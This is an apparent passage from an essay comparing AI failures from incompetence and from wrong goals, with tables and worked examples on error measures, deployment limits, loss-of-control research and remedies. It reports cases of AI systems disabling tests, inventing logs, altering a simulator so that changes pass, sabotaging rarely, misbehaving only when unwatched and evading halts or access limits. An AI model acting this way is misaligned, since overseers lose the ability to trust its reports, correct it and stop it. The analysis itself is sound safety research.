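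Averaging several answers reduces the inconsistent part of the error. If agent C's employer averages four independent answers, the variance falls from 100 to 25, the bias stays the same, and error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The researchers confirmed with o4-mini that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging works for a calculation, but it can't help once an agent has deleted a database.

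Hägele and colleagues expect industrial accidents, and give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training objectives, which can still produce consistent errors. The measure does not include how much harm an error causes, so these results cannot show whether the accidents would be small.

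### Objections to the measure

The word "incoherence" is misleading because it usually suggests a system that contradicts itself or loses its train of thought. Agent D has the lowest possible score even though it is broken and enters zero every time, while the almost perfect agent E has the highest. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their paper and blog post to say "error-incoherence", and explain that it describes the make-up of the errors regardless of how many there are. That answers the objection about agents D and E, as long as readers don't take a high score to mean that a model is ineffective.

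Graham and colleagues raise a more serious problem with the results on model size. For a multiple-choice question where the model gives one answer per attempt, the measure is approximately

(1 − p_m) ÷ (1 − p_g)

where p_m is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer, and p_g is the share that give the correct one. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, because its most common answer is the correct one. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once, it scores 0.125.

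This can make a better model look less coherent. Suppose we ask two models ten questions, ten times each. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and is right eight times out of ten on each of the others. It makes 60 errors, of which ten differ from its usual answer, so its score is about 0.17. The large model is always right on five questions and right nine times out of ten on each of the others. It makes five errors, all of which differ from its usual answer, so its score is 1. The large model therefore looks less coherent, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often as the small one.

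Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions for three families of open-weight models. By the original measure, the largest model was less coherent than the smallest in two of the families. By four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in all three families. They found the same on GPQA. The evidence that larger models become less consistent on hard questions is therefore weak.

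Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and say that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors. This is more cautious than saying that larger models are often less coherent, though the paper's abstract still reports that pattern in several settings.

The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Models reason for longer on harder questions, where we would expect more scattered errors anyway. Comparing attempts at the same question removes this difference in difficulty. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so their higher score probably means their answers were more scattered.

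Longer reasoning may accompany incoherent errors without causing them. A model that gives similar weight to several answers may reason for longer and also give different answers on different attempts. Some questions may also allow a short argument for only one answer but long arguments for several. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors more incoherent, we would expect error-incoherence to rise.

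Graham and colleagues add that a consistent system can vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the system has no preference between the options. This matters less for questions with one correct answer than for open questions about a model's values.

### Consistency does not reveal the type of failure

Wrong goals and incompetence can each produce either consistent errors (bias) or scattered ones (variance), so measuring bias and variance is not enough to tell whether a failure came from wrong goals or incompetence.

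| | Lack of skill | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors | An agent reads every European date in American order | The CoinRun agent keeps running right and ignores the coin |
| Inconsistent errors | An agent occasionally clicks the wrong button | An agent conceals failures by disabling a test in one run and inventing a log in another |

In the bottom-right case, the goal stays the same while the actions vary, so a measure of the actions would record mostly variance. A rare but deliberate failure would be even harder to recognise. If a model worked correctly in eight runs out of nine and sabotaged the ninth, its error-incoherence on a multiple-choice version of the task would be about 1, the same as for a model that makes a random mistake once in nine runs. High error-incoherence is evidence against a goal that leads to the same wrong result every time, but it cannot rule out a goal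 that affects the result only occasionally.

Consistency is still useful for predicting harm because it helps show whether the stopping time or the error rate will matter more. An operator can measure it before deployment by running the agent many times on the same task, without knowing why the agent fails.

### What a company can find out beforehand

A company deciding whether to give an agent the password to a live database can find out what the password allows, time how long its staff take to halt the agent, and practise restoring the data. What it learns helps to limit the damage from both incompetence and wrong goals. This makes it a better guide to the decision than a guess about which of the two will cause the agent's next failure, since the company cannot know that in advance.

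The type of failure can still affect how much harm is done. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* compares a military drone that cannot aim with one that has learned to shoot anyone wearing a hat. If both carry the same weapons and nobody can recall them, the second will probably kill more civilians. The type also determines the remedy, since better aim would make the second drone more dangerous.

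When the type of a failure is hard to identify, the type can also seem less important than it is. Suppose failures from wrong goals cause $100,000 of damage on average, failures from incompetence cause $20,000, and the two are equally common. If investigators mislabel 30% of each at random, the failures they attribute to wrong goals will average $76,000 of damage and those they attribute to incompetence $44,000. The difference will appear to be $32,000 instead of $80,000, and if they mislabel half of each, it will disappear.

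Investigators also make mistakes about permissions and backups, but they can usually check those details against records. If a study of real incidents found that deployment conditions predicted harm better than the type of failure did, part of the reason might be that investigators identify the conditions more accurately.

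## When incompetence is as dangerous as a wrong goal

An AI agent can damage only what it can reach, and only until someone stops it. An incompetent agent can therefore do as much harm as one with a wrong goal if the deployment fixes those limits and how much people can recover, and if either agent would damage everything it could reach before anyone acted.

Incompetence and a wrong goal are equally harmful when supervision is poor, but incompetence becomes the less harmful of the two as supervision improves. Suppose the payments agent with the $1 million account runs unwatched overnight. If it has misread a column, its wrong payments empty the account in 100 minutes. If it has learned to favour one supplier, it might empty the account with a single transfer. Either way, the money is gone by morning. If someone had stopped the agent after one minute, the misread column would have cost $10,000,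 but the wrong goal could still have cost $1 million.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes close to arguing that incompetence can be as dangerous as a wrong goal. It was written at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper describes a future "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and skill to escape human control. Either a wrong goal or what the paper calls a pure malfunction, an unforeseen error with no wrong goal behind it, could then trigger the loss of control. Its example of such an error is that older GPT models, when asked about one very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. The paper concludes that solving alignment would still leave a risk.

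Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb that needs only a spark. The comparison supports treating incompetence and a wrong goal as equally dangerous triggers, but the vulnerability has to arise first. A system with a wrong goal might gather the access it needs, whereas an incompetent one mostly depends on people to grant it. Stix and colleagues think people may well grant that access under commercial and military pressure.

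Investigators can also prejudge the dispute by inferring a wrong goal from a terrible outcome. Wrong goals are then more dangerous by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a critique of the whole concept of alignment, points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident while a misaligned one may cause none.

### Reaching a catastrophe by chance

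A system with a wrong goal may head straight for a bad outcome, whereas an incompetent one has to stumble on it. How much protection this gives depends on the number of errors. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the wrong actions open to an agent is catastrophic, and that each error picks one of them at random. The probability of at least one catastrophe in n errors is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

which is 9.5% after 100 errors, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute and gets 1% of them wrong needs about a week to make 1,000 errors. At 1,500 actions a second, the rate at which Knight Capital's software traded, it would need about a minute.

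Speed can make an incompetent AI as dangerous as one with a wrong goal only if a single wrong action is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe requires several specific errors in a row, each additional error makes the average wait a thousand times longer.

| Specific errors needed in a row | Average wait at 10 actions a minute | Average wait at 1,500 actions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days | 67 seconds |
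| 2 | 19 years | 19 hours |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 19 million years | 2,100 years |

A system that wanted the outcome and knew how to bring it about would need only the four actions in the last row.

Real errors are rarely this random. A persistent fault repeats the same wrong action, so if that action isn't catastrophic, the agent can repeat it 5,000 times without ever taking a catastrophic one. But a fairly capable agent can carry out a long chain of steps correctly and get one fact wrong. The agent at PocketOS sent a working delete command and was wrong only about what it would delete. For agents like that, the wait is much shorter than the table shows.

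### A proof that competence is the danger

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most rigorous case against the claim that incompetence is as dangerous as a wrong goal. They study objectives that score an agent only on outcomes, and they use two agents as reference points. The first has no information about its surroundings or about what its designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second knows its surroundings and maximises an arbitrary objective, so it could rearrange the world into something people would hate. The paper counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the results of these two agents.

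Their main theorem gives the least information a designer would have to supply to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold:

I ≥ K ÷ p

I is the number of bits of information that the agent's objective contains about what the designer really wants. K is large when good outcomes are rare among all possible ones. A capable agent has some chance of bringing about each outcome if it tries, and p is the highest of these chances. When p is small, the designer has to supply more information, because any one good outcome may turn out to be unattainable and the objective must therefore describe many. The researchers suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Since no designer could supply that much, a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe, while an agent acting at random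 would not.

The proof assumes that the objective never changes and that the agent fully optimises it and knows its surroundings well. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, though a second version of the theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, and that the system may not be optimising any such objective once it is in use.

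A bigger limitation for the comparison with incompetence is that the harmless agent in the proof has no knowledge, while the agents companies deploy have enough to find passwords and write working commands.

The researchers' example of a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid shows why the agent's surroundings matter. They argue that a random agent is unlikely to do much harm, because it would need considerable skill even to produce a change that the utility accepts. That protection comes from whoever reviews the changes, and it would disappear if the agent could write directly to the live system.

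Their example also shows that a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence when working checks are in place, because it can give an agent a reason to defeat them. An agent that scores well for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests notices that most outages are protective shutdowns. It loosens the safety thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could loosen the same thresholds by confusing two units, but it would have no reason to alter the simulator, and the tests might well catch the mistake.

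### Optimising an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content recommendation system. The designer's utility is the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective counts only the first two. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100.

Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The squares of these values add up to 100, and the designer's utility is 16.

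| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | System's own score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the designer | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End, if nothing can fall below 0 | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, if diversity and well-being cannot fall below 4 | 5.8 each | 4 each | 11.7 | 19.7 |

The system helps the designer at first, but it keeps going because its own score is still rising, and the designer ends up worse off than before. If the neglected features cannot fall below 4, the same system with the same wrong objective leaves the designer better off.

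The general theorem has no such protection, because it assumes that the robot can reduce a neglected feature as far as necessary and has unlimited time. In a real deployment, a limit on what the system may change also limits how far a neglected feature can fall, and a halt ends the optimisation early. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the parity argument, which assumes that authority and time are fixed.

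Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when human correction is enough. If the robot could waste resources freely, it might destroy a huge amount of a neglected feature for a tiny gain, so only switching it off at once would guarantee against a loss. If it wastes nothing, the human can keep improving the outcome by revising the objective at regular intervals, provided the robot moves slowly. The distance it can cover between two revisions is at most its speed multiplied by the time between them, the same product that determines the loss from a persistent fault. They also assume, without proving it, that the robot does not hinder the human's revisions.

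The example is far simpler than any real recommendation system. When the NeurIPS conference accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in 2020, one concern listed in the published summary of the reviews was whether the results apply to real settings.

### When a system changes its own limits

Incompetence is as dangerous as a wrong goal only if the agent's authority, the stopping time and the recoverable share are also the same for both failures. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason they might differ. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike a capable system that seeks power, it doesn't try to spread or to stop people from cleaning it up. Carlsmith accepts that systems that don't seek power could do a lot of harm, but argues that this harm is more easily limited by the power they already have.

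*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how such a system might delay discovery. If it knows how its supervisors work, it can misbehave only when they are unlikely to notice. Punishing the misbehaviour they do catch may then teach it to misbehave more subtly, which the supervisors would find hard to tell from real improvement.

The payments example gives an idea of the possible effect, starting from the case where a person stops the faulty agent after 30 minutes.

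| What changes | Paid out in error | Recovered | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | 80% | $60,000 |
| The fault stays hidden for eight hours, by when recovery is harder | $1 million, the whole account | 20% | $800,000 |
| The agent also gains access to other accounts, so the money does not run out | $4.8 million | 20% | $3.84 million |

The last loss is 64 times the first, though the agent pays no faster.

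But an agent can hide a fault unintentionally by reporting work as done without evidence, as in some of the coding incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas studied. If the payments agent wrongly reports that it has checked every payment against its invoice, its supervisor may not look until morning, and the company would then lose the same $800,000. The incident data do not measure how much longer faults ran because of false reports.

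An incompetent agent can also widen its access, as the agent at PocketOS did when it picked up a token meant for another job. If someone revokes the token, an agent that merely came across it has little reason to look for another, although agents do sometimes work around obstacles to finish an ordinary task. A system whose goal depends on keeping its access has a stronger reason to keep looking, and that reason lasts as long as people try to remove its access.

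Not every wrong goal leads to resistance, either. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although most of the extra keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves. This goal didn't lead it to resist correction, because the game contained no operators and no way to affect them. A system has a reason to resist only if it can foresee that people will interfere, the interference would set back its goal, and it has some means of preventing it.

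*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to arguments for catastrophe. Definitions of misalignment usually cover any goal or behaviour that people did not intend or want. Misalignment in this sense does not show that a system would pursue its goals to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument needs a much stronger premise, such as that the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The objection refutes the view that every wrong goal is an existential threat, but not the narrower point that a wrong goal sometimes gives a system a reason to resist correction, while lack of skill alone does not.

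### What happens as AI improves

Ngo and colleagues explain why wrong goals could become more dangerous as AI systems get more skilled, even if incompetence becomes less of a problem. They consider a system that plans with two learned models. The first, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The second, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward that state will bring. Improving the first model makes the system less likely to blunder. But if the second model is biased towards the wrong outcomes, better predictions also help the system reach those outcomes. For example, a delivery robot that values speed far above safety would become better at finding gaps in traffic that no careful driver would use.

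Greater skill can also increase the harm from accidents, because people give more authority to systems they trust. Suppose a company's agent makes ten serious mistakes a year that cost $1,000 each, or $10,000 in total. Its successor makes only one a year, but the company trusts it with a hundred times as much money, so that mistake costs $100,000, ten times the previous yearly loss.

This weakens the idea that progress will solve incompetence, but it does not make incompetence as dangerous as a wrong goal. A successor with a wrong goal would have the same authority. If better skill does not make wrong goals rarer, the expected loss from them rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for accidents. The two would be equally dangerous again only if developers also became about ten times better at preventing wrong goals.

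Recent indirect evidence suggests that AI agents' faults are becoming rarer and their authority is growing. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke fewer rules, and Anthropic's figures show its coding agent working for longer stretches with less supervision. Neither set of figures measures how much money or data the agents could destroy, so we can't tell from them which trend is faster.

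Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to keep gaining authority, because companies and governments benefit more from a capable system when they give it more tools and permissions. But a few expensive accidents could reverse the trend for a while, as when Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways.

### Severe accidents and permanent loss of control

Much of the disagreement about incompetence comes from confusing how bad an accident could be with whether people could recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe but recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation beyond repair, and the loss of any meaningful human influence over the future, perhaps while people live in comfort. A financial crash or a regional war could be terrible, but it is not one of these outcomes.

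Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios on severity and persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. Accidents can clearly be severe, but it is much less clear that they could continue despite people's efforts to stop them.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that even firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to eventually revive the species. The team thought it was possible, but immensely difficult, to cause extinction with a combination of pathogens or with extremely powerful greenhouse gases. The AI would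 need to have extinction as its objective, control the necessary physical systems, win people's help, hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

Vermeer concludes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". The team had asked whether an AI could succeed if it tried, so its scenarios were all deliberate, and the conclusion is weaker evidence about accidents than it sounds. Even so, an accident would have to kill everyone, including people who had isolated themselves, with nothing directing it towards the survivors.

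| Outcome | Could a short chain of errors cause it? | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A company loses its database | Yes, as at PocketOS | No usable copy exists anywhere |
| A market collapses within minutes | Yes, and simple trading programs contributed to one in 2010 | Lasting damage to banks and businesses that nobody manages to repair |
| A false alarm leads to nuclear war | Possibly, if officers or automatic systems act on it | Survivors cannot rebuild |
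| Humans go extinct | Very unlikely | Something reaches the last scattered survivors |
| An AI system seizes control | No | The system keeps defeating attempts to regain control |
| People gradually hand over control | No, because it takes many decisions over years | People lose every realistic way to take decisions back |

The third row shows how much harm incompetence could do without a wrong goal. A simple technical fault caused Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, and a war started by such a fault could have killed a large part of humanity. An accident could therefore be worse than any disaster in history and still fall short of the permanent outcomes.

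For an accident to have a permanent outcome, according to Sienicki and Sienicki, the failure has to have serious effects, spread widely, survive attempts to stop it, and then defeat attempts to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, since showing that an AI system could start a disaster does not show that people would fail to end it. An accident gets through each step only if circumstances happen to be bad enough, whereas a system that opposes people can work on every step, for example by blocking the first attempt to stop it and then preparing for the next.

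The same reasoning does not apply to gradual loss of control, which needs no opponent. If governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI, people might eventually be unable to run essential services without it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If poor software disrupted a country's food supply, its people would have lost control over getting food, even though the software had no plan.

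Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels, so people can lose it at one level and still have it at a higher one. A country whose food software fails, for example, may still be able to replace the software. Incompetence would contribute to a permanent loss of control only if people had also lost the skills or institutions needed to replace the software. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to take those decisions back.

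Researchers who stress accidents and those who stress power-seeking can therefore both be right, because they are describing different cases. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures will usually look like industrial accidents, while Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most salient route to the worst case, existential catastrophe.

The two priorities conflict when someone has to divide money and attention between them. Suppose AI accidents cause $100 billion of damage a year, and someone values humanity's future at $1,000 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing that future then counts as much as all the accidents. If the chance is 1 in a million, the accidents count a hundred times as much. Supporters of either priority can reach their conclusion with numbers that nobody can check. Vermeer doubted that such estimates were much use to policymakers, but he supports research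 on AI safety, partly because the same precautions also reduce smaller, more certain harms.

### Which remedies work against both failures

Some precautions limit the damage whatever caused the failure, while others make one failure less dangerous and the other more so.

| Remedy | Against incompetence | Against a wrong goal | If the system works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | It may find other access or persuade people to grant it |
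| Faster stopping | Ends a persistent fault sooner | Ends the pursuit sooner | It may hide the problem or block the halt |
| Separate backups | Restore lost data | Restore lost data | It may hide the loss until the good copies expire |
| Skill training | Makes errors rarer | May make the pursuit more effective | It has more skill to use against people |
| Limits on capability | May make errors more common | Put extreme outcomes out of reach | It is less able to get round other limits |
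| Correcting the objective | Does little | Addresses the cause | It may behave well only while people are watching |

Stix and colleagues recommend starting with the agent's surroundings because nobody yet understands well enough which skills or tendencies lead to a loss of control. They mainly advise giving an agent only the access its task requires, but they expect this to become less effective over time. Tight limits make a capable system less useful, so its owners will be tempted to loosen them. Much more advanced systems might also persuade people to grant wider access, or find ways around the limits. The temptation to loosen limits is a problem for both incompetence and wrong goals, whereas deliberate evasion is mainly a problem with wrong goals.

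Skill training is the most contested remedy in the table. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) contrasts harms from incompetence with harms from misdirected competence. Researchers worried about misinformation will want models to hallucinate less, but those worried about AI takeover may object to making models more competent unless developers also add specific countermeasures. A model that understands its situation better could also scheme against its overseers more effectively.

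Jha and colleagues show that the two aims can conflict, but they do not measure how often they do. For a hospital choosing software to summarise patients' records, fewer false statements are clearly an improvement, because the software has little scope to pursue a goal of its own. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent with broad access, because the same training could make it better at evading checks.

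Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with an imperfect objective can do better than an uninformed one if its designers restrain its optimisation by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Developers can restrain a system by stopping training early or keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier version. But they cannot use the proof to work out how much restraint a particular system needs. A restrained agent may also blunder more often, so developers would need tight permissions and good backups to limit the damage.

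Limits work best when the agent cannot change them. A hosting company can refuse to delete data whatever the agent sends, and it can keep a copy that none of the agent's passwords can unlock. An operator can halt the agent by cutting its network connection instead of asking it to stop. An incompetent agent could not disable these limits by accident, and one with a wrong goal would have to deceive or recruit a person to get past them.
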